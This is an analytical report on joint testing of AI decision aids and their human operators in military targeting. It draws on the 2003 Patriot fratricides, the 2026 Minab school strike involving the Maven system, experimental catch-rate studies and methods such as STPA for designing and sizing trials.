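| F/A-18: missile in flight | Nobody aborted it | Operators could abort | Crews still believed in the missile | Drills stressed routine over judgement |

### What changed after the losses

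The British recommendations covered the aircraft as well as the people. The commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and wanted each aircraft's IFF checked with a control authority after take-off. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that classified objects better.

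The quickest change came after the second loss, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this practically took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but many people could have died if the enemy had had missiles left. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

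The Army later replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Instructors also began to teach with incidents like those of 2003 and to show trainees how to question the system's classifications. But the Army did not lengthen the courses much, and by moving soldiers between jobs, it still kept many from becoming proficient.

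Tests suggest that these changes did not solve the problem. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley reports that friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that produce them were still far too common in the test, and that the crews had not met their training objectives beforehand. A few years later, the Pentagon's head of operational testing concluded that Patriot's growing complexity required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

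### The school at Minab, 28 February 2026

The fullest account of the Minab strike is a Bloomberg investigation, available in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who said they could share only part of what they knew.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that builders had walled it off from the base and added new entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

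In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The analyst met four of the five conditions for stopping a mishap almost seven years before the accident. The unmet condition was a way to get the correction to the people who would later choose targets.

In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and uses AI to help staff plan operations. Staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but the officials said much of that work took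 several minutes with Maven.

Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why. CNN reported in July that staff had bypassed warnings about stale intelligence. If both reports are right, missing warnings cannot be the whole explanation.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists did not review the site. Such reviews were optional but had become routine in recent years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the specialists' teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning.

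The cuts could make checking targets much slower on a day like this. If a specialist needs only five minutes to compare a target with a recent satellite image, 1,000 targets take roughly 83 hours of work. Ten people could finish in a little over eight hours, but one person would need about three and a half days without sleep. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab, but it would have included a map of the civilians nearby, and the playground had been visible from space for years.

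Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Iranian state broadcaster PressTV gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), and the Russian state agency Sputnik gives more than 170 in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026).

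### An unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. Sputnik, citing CNN, reports that the first two stages of the damage assessment confirmed this within a week, but that the Pentagon never authorised the third stage, meant to identify what led to the strike. A separate inquiry began in March. Its investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

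Officials said in September that this inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said it was still investigating. Both houses of Congress were working on bills to force the release of the findings. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026.

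Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. They said it had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Regardless of legal guilt, the strike can still count as an accident if the military did not mean to hit a school.

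### Humans, AI or both

Semafor reported in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. The available record supports this. The site's classification was out of date long before anyone entered it into Maven, and no public evidence shows that a learned model misidentified the school as a base. Outdated records have also contributed to such disasters without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because the databases that planners checked did not show the embassy's new address.

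The officials in the inquiry said that some staff relied too much on AI. This is compatible with Semafor's explanation, because some people left an error in the record and others assumed that software would catch it. Over-reliance on AI is a human failing, though a system can encourage it. Maven may also have contributed by speeding up the work, since staff who spend hours on a list have more chances to look at a photograph. But the order to attack on such a scale would have put staff under pressure whatever software they used.

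Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users of tools like Maven often form working assumptions that differ from the contract. Maven may therefore have done what the contract required, while staff at Central Command relied on a check that the contract did not include.

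After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. According to a person familiar with the work, these functions have already caught some anomalies. Nobody has said publicly how many they miss, or whether they would have caught the error at Minab. The change could make over-reliance worse, because staff who had wrongly assumed that Maven checked for old data now have some reason to believe it does.

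| Point | What people did | Design | Trust | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site record | Nobody updated the classification | Main database kept the old entry | Later users took it as current | Not publicly known |
| Note of 2019 | Analyst spotted the changes and logged them | Note sat in an unconnected system | The note could not lower anyone's trust in the record | Not publicly known |
| Target list | Staff put the site forward | Maven shortened hours of work to minutes | Some expected Maven to flag stale data | Source of the expectation unclear |
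| Stale-data warnings | Staff bypassed them, according to CNN | Staff could proceed despite them | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Civilian-harm review | Commanders left the team out | Review was optional | Not publicly known | One specialist remained |
| Later reviews and launch | Nobody stopped the strike | Maven sat between the intelligence and the reviewers | Reviewers may have relied on earlier checks | Not publicly known |

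The training column is nearly empty because the inquiry is unpublished. If Central Command had taught its staff that Maven did not check the age of its data and they forgot, repeating the training would probably help little. If nobody had told them, a short briefing might have kept them from assuming that it did.

### Where "flawed system" and "operator error" overlap

Investigators often divide the blame for an accident between a flawed system and an operator's error. The Tornado loss shows why this does not work. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and that a delay in firing probably would have too. The broken transponder and the decision to fire can therefore each account for the whole loss, so their shares would add up to 200 per cent, even without counting the missile criteria or the missing radio equipment.

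The order to ready the launchers is hard to classify for a different reason. The director made a mistake because he or she did not know, or did not remember, how the machine worked. The Army board that recommended a reprimand treated this as a personal failure. Yet the same action readied the launchers in one mode and fired them in the other, and units had adopted the standby arrangement only days earlier. Running other trained directors through the same events would help to settle the question. The later Weapon Safe setting removed the hazard, however the mistake is classified.

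Whether the system or its operators failed at Minab depends on what counts as the system. If it is only Palantir's software, Maven may have been sound and the staff who misunderstood it made the error. Under the Department of Defense's broader definition, which includes data and personnel, the system was flawed because its main database was wrong and had no link to the analyst's correction. Under that definition, the people who failed to update the record were both part of the flawed system and operators who made an error.

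Under the draft US scheme for reporting incidents caused by faults in AI systems, an official who drew the system's boundary around Maven could leave Minab out of the count, but might report it if the boundary included the database. The commander of the next operation needs to know whether the target records are current, which neither classification would show.

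## Why interaction, trust and training cannot be assessed apart

A test of Maven's software alone might have passed it before the Minab strike, and a test of the targeting staff alone might have passed them too. If staff expected the software to make a check that it did not make, neither test would have found the gap. Joint assessment looks for gaps of this kind. Testers run the machine, its interface and representative trained operators as one system, and measure how often the whole leads to a mishap. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

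1. How often a system causes mishaps depends on how often the machine errs and how often the operator catches its errors.
2. The operator's catch rate depends on the interface, on trust and on training.
3. A change to the machine, or to any of these three, can alter the effect of the others.
4. So a machine, an interface and a crew that each pass their own test may still be unsafe together.

The first premise is mostly arithmetic, and the evidence on displays, trust and training already supports the second. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists motivation and technical support as further influences.

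The conclusion depends on the third premise. If that premise were false, testers could measure the catch rate once and apply it to every later model. Suppose a new display shades the labels to which a recogniser assigns low confidence, and a new course teaches operators what the shading means. Suppose also that operators with only the display or only the course still catch 20 per cent of errors, while operators with both catch 70 per cent. Testers who tried the display and the course separately would find no benefit from either.

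### Two models and one crew

The share of final decisions that are wrong is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *o*,

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that operators catch, and *o* is the share of its correct outputs that operators wrongly override. The figures below are invented to show how the parts interact.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Older model, wary crew | Newer model, trusting crew |
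|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Wrong outputs caught | 180 (90%) | 10 (20%) |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 20 (0.2%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 98 (1%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| All wrong decisions | 118 | 50 |

The newer model makes a quarter as many errors as the older one, but twice as many go uncaught because the crew has come to trust it and rarely checks its outputs. To do as well as before, the crew would have to catch 60 per cent of the newer model's errors. If testers assumed that the crew still caught 90 per cent, they would predict that 0.05 per cent of outputs would be uncaught errors, when the true figure is 0.4 per cent, eight times as high.

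Only the newer model would pass a rule that the model alone must err in no more than 1 per cent of cases, but only the older one would pass a rule that no more than 0.3 per cent of outputs may be uncaught errors.

The wary crew rejects many correct outputs, so it makes more wrong decisions in total, but the harm depends on which outputs it rejects. Rejecting a correct "launcher" label leaves a launcher intact, which may lead to deaths but does not normally count as a mishap, whereas rejecting a correct "civilian" label may kill civilians. If one in ten wrong overrides kills civilians, and every uncaught model error also causes a mishap, the older model leads to about 30 mishaps and the newer one to 41. If half do, the newer model is safer, which tests of the model alone could not show.

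If the newer model were accurate enough, fewer errors would also get through than before, even if the crew caught none. An error rate of 0.1 per cent would be low enough.

### Whether catch rates really change

The experiment closest to this example comes from recruitment. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on the applicants' mathematical ability, which an international survey had already measured. Some recruiters had an AI adviser that was right about 85 per cent of the time, others had one that was right about 75 per cent, and they knew how accurate their adviser was. Those with the weaker adviser spent longer on each application and judged more accurately.

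This difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined the decision with the recruiter's confidence, not on a count of right and wrong decisions. Both groups also did better than recruiters with no AI. The most useful result for the third premise is that more experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker adviser, but worse with the stronger one. Assessing the recruiters alone could not have shown whether experience would help.

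People may also catch a smaller share of errors because errors have become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that annotators, who label data for AI systems, missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one study, where 10 per cent of items were targets, the average annotator missed more than half of them, and pooling judgements from more people raised the miss rate. In the worked example, the errors the crew has to spot fall from one output in 50 to one in 200.

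Supervisors also find it harder to tell whether anyone is checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) assumes that the catch rate depends on effort, and proves that if employers pay only for accurate final output, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI improves. Soldiers don't work for accuracy bonuses, but their commanders have a similar problem. A crew that stopped checking would make about two errors in every hundred decisions with the older model, which a commander might notice, but only one in every two hundred with the newer model.

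More reliable machines usually help. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people are faster and more accurate with highly reliable aids than with less reliable ones, and an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time can be worse than none. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. The reversal in the worked example may therefore be uncommon, but joint assessment is still necessary if catch rates change enough between models that a figure measured with one is badly wrong for the next.

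### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of such experiments. It reports results in Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Across 106 experiments, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that combining them gained 0.46 where people had been better alone and lost 0.54 where the AI had been. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction.

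The same three researchers have since built a version that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers up to October 2026. It found a similar pattern, with human-AI combinations scoring 0.53 higher than people alone but 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. But only 171 of the results, about 9 per cent, came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The other results cannot show whether adding a person improved or worsened the AI's performance.

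Given these averages, testers cannot assume that adding a person improves a good machine's performance. But the averages do not show that a weapon would be safer without its operator. They count all errors equally, and a crew that lowers average accuracy might still stop the few errors that would kill someone.

People can make a good machine's results worse by overruling it when it is right. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a lie-detection model was 90 per cent accurate, while people who saw its predictions were 76 per cent accurate. Per thousand statements, the model would make 100 errors and the people 240, so the people must have overruled at least 140 of the model's 900 correct answers. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people responsible for a decision want to contribute something and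 underestimate how good the system is.

How much people gain from trusting AI more depends on the model. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both models from 2024. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, correcting this distrust added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. Whether a course that taught people to trust AI more looked useful could therefore depend on which model the trainees had.

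More trust can do harm when the person and the machine rely on the same evidence. Suppose an analyst and a recogniser examine the same blurred picture, and each puts the odds that it shows a launcher at 4 to 1. An analyst who treats these estimates as independent multiplies them to get 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if both relied on the same features of the picture, the odds remain 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. An analyst who distrusts the recogniser makes a smaller mistake, so training that removed the distrust without explaining the overlap would make the analyst's judgement worse. Kong and colleagues show that a more capable AI can also lower accuracy for people who count shared evidence twice.

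The interface also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which the model had low confidence, where human judgement should be most useful. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted 77 per cent of the correct ones and 61 per cent of the incorrect ones. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same over-reliance.

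Catch rates may even change within an hour. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote computer code, sometimes with a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking operators how sure they are cannot replace counting what they miss. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

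Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Eleven cases are too few to give a reliable rate. If the effect is real, a trial with many errors in one afternoon will overstate how vigilant operators will be in service.

Some combinations of human and machine work well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking legal filings were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26 per cent faster with an assistant that supplied citations than without it. The citations let reviewers look at the original text, which may be why they worked faster without losing accuracy. The experimenters could show the benefit only because they measured reviewers with and without the assistant.

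### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) have been a good opportunity to measure military operators and AI together. Software teams spend about two weeks building planning tools alongside the operators who will try them. Aerospace America reports that the first sprint, in 2025, cut average decision time to a seventh. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force said the faster decisions involved no more mistakes than people made alone.

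The task in the second sprint was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. The AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Some of the tools' plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gives the example of a plan that specified an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. The Department of Defense nevertheless said that the tools' accuracy was on par with human performance, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

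The department also reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions for ten seconds each would take an operator nearly 17 hours. The speed that makes the tools attractive therefore also reduces the share of bad plans anyone can catch, especially if the errors are as subtle as a missed cloud.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third sprint, in September 2025, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of the plans people made in about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) includes caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and used unclassified stand-ins for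 real performance data. The company behind the best tool had also put a lot of work into cleaning up the briefing material for it. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 per cent figure may therefore be weak evidence that the tools had stopped making errors like the one with the infrared weapon.

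These figures describe the tools and the people separately. The published accounts do not give the share of bad plans that operators caught or the share of good ones they rejected, but they do report that operators' trust rose. One lieutenant, Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said that this had increased her trust. Whether greater trust is reasonable depends on how operators use the plans, which a reported rise in trust does not show. It is reasonable if they treat the plans as drafts and fix the remaining fifth, but it would be dangerous if they began to approve them unchanged.

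A later sprint came closer to a joint test. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that compared runs with and without the companies' tools, and says an Air Force laboratory contributed human-factors analysis. The article gives no error or catch rates.

### Separate offices and separate certificates

Safety engineers and specialists in human systems integration (HSI) often work under different rules. The preface to the Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide for uncrewed systems states that the guide does not offer comprehensive advice on HSI or discuss specific HSI risks. Yet the guide lists human-machine trust and interaction among the issues that can make autonomous systems unsafe, and says that operators need training in what a system can and cannot do.

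The guide can reasonably leave out human systems integration (HSI), which other Pentagon documents cover. But the share of errors an operator catches depends on both HSI and the guide's own field, so each group can reasonably leave it to the other. This gap matters more because a programme can claim a lower software control category for adding an operator without measuring that share.

The Royal Navy makes a similar division. Equipment authorities show that a ship or weapon is "safe to operate", while training authorities and commanding officers ensure that people "operate safely". *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a 2024 naval engineering paper by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, calls these "two distinct silos" and compares them to a car's roadworthiness certificate and its driver's licence. The division used to work for the same reason it works for cars. A car that passes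 its test behaves much the same for any licensed driver, and it will usually behave the same next month. A recogniser, however, may behave differently after an update, while its operators' certificates stay valid.

Spayne and colleagues conclude that neither existing category can handle AI, because the usual software ratings do not suit unpredictable models and organisations set up to train people cannot validate training data. They propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", where the other two overlap. They were still testing the idea in interviews when they wrote.

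The new category would fill a gap, since somebody has to examine the model and its data, but it mainly concerns the machine's own decision-making. Where an operator approves each output, somebody must also measure how well the operator and machine work together, and a third certificate awarded separately would not do that.

### The cost of testing everything together

The strongest objection to joint assessment is its cost and the amount of testing it needs. Spayne and colleagues report that the expense of assuring autonomous systems has already kept projects from getting past the concept stage, and joint tests add the cost of trained crews. In the worked example, 0.2 per cent of outputs are uncaught errors with one model and 0.4 per cent with the other. Testers would need nearly 12,000 decisions with each model, or about 200 hours at one decision a minute, to have a four in five chance of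 detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard.

The results are also hard to repeat. A crew learns from taking a test, so it does not start a second run in the same state, and small changes in the task can affect the results more than the design being tested. Participants in the coding study fixed 8 per cent of the hidden defects in one task and 75 per cent in another. And if the whole system fails, testers cannot tell from the final figure whether the model, the screen or the training was at fault.

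Testing the parts separately is still necessary. Engineers can run a recogniser on a million archived pictures overnight, find that it fails in forest, and send it back before any crew spends a day on it. Spayne and colleagues also want conventional hardware and software checks to continue alongside their new category. But a test without operators cannot measure *c* or *o*, so it cannot give the final risk figure for a system that relies on operators.

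Joint tests can still reveal the cause of a failure. If testers record the machine's output as well as the operator's decision, they can calculate *e*, *c* and *o* from the same trial. Kong and colleagues also divide the loss of accuracy into a part caused by double-counting shared evidence and a part caused by too little trust. An AI that supplies what the person lacks would remedy the first, and better-calibrated trust would remedy the second. They could estimate trust precisely from their data but could tell much less about whether people noticed the overlap in evidence, so the method may not always identify the cause.

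In some systems, testing the model alone is almost enough. Suppose a turret chooses its own targets and its operator can only stop it from firing. A wrong override then leaves an enemy unharmed but cannot cause a strike on civilians. If a 0.5 per cent rate of wrong targets is acceptable even when nobody intervenes, and that rate holds in the conditions where the turret will be used, the programme does not need to know how many errors operators catch. If it relies on operators to reduce the rate to 0.05 per cent, it has to show that they catch nine errors in ten with the particular model, screen and training it uses.

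## How joint assessment is done

To show that operators catch nine errors in ten, testers first need to know which errors to present to them. Analysts can look for these errors on paper while the design is still easy to change. Testers then run trials with operators, and the number of trials limits how low a mishap rate the programme can claim.

### Working through one unsafe action

The Army's aviation and missile command recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for finding unsafe actions. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, describes its four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Third, for each order, they ask when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it, or ending it too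 soon or too late would create a hazard. Finally, they look for why a controller might act in any of these unsafe ways.

In a hypothetical version of the turret that guards a base, the recogniser labels each vehicle once, when the camera first picks it up. A tracker then follows the vehicle and, if it passes behind a building, predicts where it will come out. The operator's approval to fire lasts until the operator cancels it.

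A launcher approaches, the recogniser labels it correctly and the operator approves. The launcher then drives behind a storehouse and stops. A school bus comes out on the far side, just where the tracker expects the launcher, so the tracker transfers the label to the bus and the turret fires.

The loss is the death of civilians, and the hazard is an armed turret aimed at a vehicle that nobody has identified. In the control structure, the operator sends "approve" and "cancel" commands to the turret's computer and gets back video, a label and a status light. The operator's unsafe control action is to leave the approval in force after the camera has lost sight of the approved vehicle.

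| Why the approval stays in force | Possible change | What to try in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| The screen keeps showing "launcher, approved", so the operator thinks the camera still sees it | Mark the position as a prediction | Hide a vehicle and ask the operator where it is |
| An earlier software version cancelled approvals when a vehicle vanished | Restore that behaviour, or retrain before the update | Include operators who know the earlier version |
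| The operator is answering the radio | Sound an alert when the camera loses the vehicle | Add radio traffic at that moment |
| The operator cancels, but the signal arrives after the shot | Make the turret wait for a fresh approval after any gap | Measure the delay from button to gun |

A list of hazards by component would probably include a recogniser that mislabels, a tracker that loses its target and a firing circuit that sticks. None of these happened, because every component worked as specified. Requiring fresh approval after any gap is probably the best remedy in the table, since it changes the design and doesn't depend on the operator noticing anything.

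STPA gives no probabilities, so analysts cannot use it to tell how often operators would leave an approval in force. It also depends heavily on the diagram. If analysts leave out the commander, they will not ask whether an order from above might rush the operator. The work also grows quickly. Ten possible orders, each with four ways to go wrong, make 40 questions before analysts consider different weather or workloads.

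### Failures between the human and the machine

STPA concentrates on orders, whereas a method from the British engineering firm Synoptix concentrates on the information that the human and the machine exchange. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give each partner a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and every arrow between the loops marks an exchange that could fail.

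For each arrow, analysts ask whether the operator uses the output as the designer intended, or misuses, abuses or disuses it. They also ask six questions about the output itself. The examples below apply these questions to military systems.

| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? | A recogniser mislabels one vehicle in twenty |
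| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | Most of the errors are in forest |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | A chatbot summarises one report in two conflicting ways |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input greatly change the output? | A label flips between "lorry" and "launcher" as the vehicle turns |
| Uncertainty | Does the system handle and report confidence properly? | The screen shows 98 per cent for an unfamiliar object |
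| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually at the edge of the intended conditions? | Accuracy collapses in the first snow |

The analysts make each failure specific to the system, then trace its causes and effects through the diagram. Larwood and colleagues demonstrate this on an invented aid that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They took the idea from an event in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency.

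In one type of failure, the controller cannot understand the aid's recommendation in time. This may happen because the data are unusual and at the edge of the conditions the aid was designed for, or because small changes in the input keep changing the recommendation. After several such experiences, the controller may ignore the aid altogether or accept its recommendations without understanding them.

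A component hazard list would normally include a wrong recommendation but could easily omit a correct one that nobody can read in time. The example also shows how the same fault can lead to disuse by one controller and misuse by another.

Designers can reduce some of these failures by smoothing the output. A recogniser could change its label to "launcher" only when the score rises above 60 per cent, and back to "lorry" only when it falls below 40. The label would flicker less, but a wrong one would stay on the screen longer. Designers would need to run a trial to find out whether operators do better with the steadier label.

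Like interdependence analysis, the method of Larwood and colleagues makes designers look at each exchange between human and machine, and it produces a list of situations worth testing. Analysts rely largely on their own judgement to trace causes and effects. Larwood and colleagues report no comparison with other methods, and they say theirs does not replace human-factors or safety engineering.

### Behaviour, surveys and interviews

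The CDAO's test guidance of April 2024 divides human systems integration into 13 concepts, including operators' mental models, situational awareness and trust in the system. No single instrument can measure all of these, so the office recommends combining observations of behaviour with surveys and interviews.

An invented case shows why testers need logs, surveys and interviews. An analyst approves a wrong label, and the computer's log shows that this took four seconds and that the analyst never opened the video. In a survey, the analyst reports a light workload and high trust. From the log and survey alone, the testers might put the error down to complacency. In an interview, however, the analyst explains that they took the green border around the label to mean that a second sensor had confirmed it. The border meant only that the recogniser had finished processing, so the designers should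 change it.

The CDAO warns that surveys measure only perceived awareness, which Endsley's review found to be a poor guide to actual awareness. In an alternative that Endsley developed in the 1980s, testers freeze a simulation without notice, blank the screens and ask the operator where each vehicle is and what it is about to do, then compare the answers with the recording. But the freezes interrupt the operator's work, and testers cannot freeze a live exercise.

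The choice of operators can change the result as much as the choice of measure. The CDAO wants tests to use representative operators rather than "golden crews", hand-picked teams that are better than those who will use the system in service. If a recogniser mislabels 2 per cent of vehicles and a golden crew catches 80 per cent of the errors, 0.4 per cent of vehicles remain mislabelled. If an ordinary crew catches only 40 per cent of the errors, 1.2 per cent remain mislabelled.

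Testers also have to let operators decide whether to use the system. If a trial's instructions require everyone to consult the recogniser and act on its label, the log will show everyone relying on it, including those who would have switched it off in service, so the trial measures obedience to the instructions. To measure reliance, testers need to leave operators another way to do the job, such as searching the video themselves, and make that alternative as slow or tiring as it would be in service.

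A simple count of accepted labels can mislead because it doesn't show whether the operator rejected the right ones. Two operators might each see 100 labels, 20 of them wrong, and accept 80. If the first rejects exactly the 20 wrong labels and the second rejects 20 at random, the second catches only about four errors and lets through about 16.

### A trial of a target recogniser

The plan below is for a recogniser that was trained on desert video and that a unit may also have to use in snow. The numbers are illustrative.

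| Part of the plan | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 12 who have just finished the normal course, and 12 with a year's experience of the previous version | New operators may lack skill, and experienced ones may have outdated habits |
| Sessions | Five of two hours each: two in desert, two in snow, and one without the recogniser that mixes both | The last session shows what the recogniser adds |
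| Material | 240 vehicles a session, from recordings in which testers know what each vehicle is | Testers can score every decision |
| Seeded errors | Six wrong labels in each session with the recogniser | Every operator meets some errors, but not enough to expect one every minute |
| Workload | A second video feed, radio calls and a commander who asks for decisions | Operators would rarely watch a single screen in silence |
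| Freedom | Operators may open the full video, ignore the label or pass the decision to a superior | Testers can observe reliance |
| Records | True identity, label, decision, time taken, video use and confidence, then a survey and an interview | Testers can count the errors and investigate their causes |

The seeded errors should be mistakes the recogniser made on other recordings, because errors that testers invent may be easier to spot. They should include both launchers it missed and civilian vehicles it labelled as launchers. Half of the operators should start with the snow condition, so that practice does not favour one condition.

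The trial takes 240 hours of operators' time. In each condition, each group of 12 sees 144 wrong labels. If a group catches half of them, the true catch rate is probably between about 42 and 58 per cent. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because one careless operator could account for many of the misses.

Testers then multiply the share of errors that operators miss by the recogniser's real error rate, which engineers can measure on thousands of recordings without a crew. Suppose the recogniser mislabels 1 per cent of vehicles in desert and 10 per cent in snow, and operators miss a quarter of those errors in desert and half in snow. Uncaught errors make up 0.25 per cent of labels in desert and 5 per cent in snow. If the programme had set a limit of 0.3 per cent before the trial, the commander could accept the recogniser for desert and forbid it in snow.

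A two-hour session cannot reproduce the effect of several months of correct labels, so the unit would have to keep measuring after the recogniser enters service, for example with occasional test clips like the planted images that airport screeners see. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept decisions, which could reveal an operator who has stopped rejecting anything.

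### How many trials a safety claim needs

If the chance of a mishap on each decision is *p*, the chance of *n* decisions without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than *p*, testers need enough error-free decisions to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

| Claimed mishap rate per decision | Error-free decisions needed | Operator time at one decision every 30 seconds |
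|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 25,000 hours |

The decisions in the last row would take one operator more than 12 years of full-time work. If one mishap occurs during the test, the number of decisions needed to support a claimed mishap rate of 1 in 1,000 rises from 3,000 to about 4,700.

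MIL-STD-882E sets the boundary of its Improbable level at one in a million over the life of an item, not for each decision. A turret that makes 1,000 decisions in its life would therefore need an error rate of about one in a billion per decision. Demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion error-free trials, which is more than any programme can run with human operators.

Testers can shorten the work by seeding errors. Suppose the recogniser is wrong once in 100 labels and the programme claims that only one label in 10,000 is both wrong and uncaught. For the claim to hold, operators must miss no more than one wrong label in 100, and testers could support this if operators caught all of 300 wrong labels. At the density in the plan above, 300 wrong labels take 12,000 decisions instead of 30,000. A higher density would save more time but would also make operators more watchful than they are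 in service. In practice the test would probably refute the claim, because operators in the experiments described earlier caught far fewer than 99 per cent of errors.

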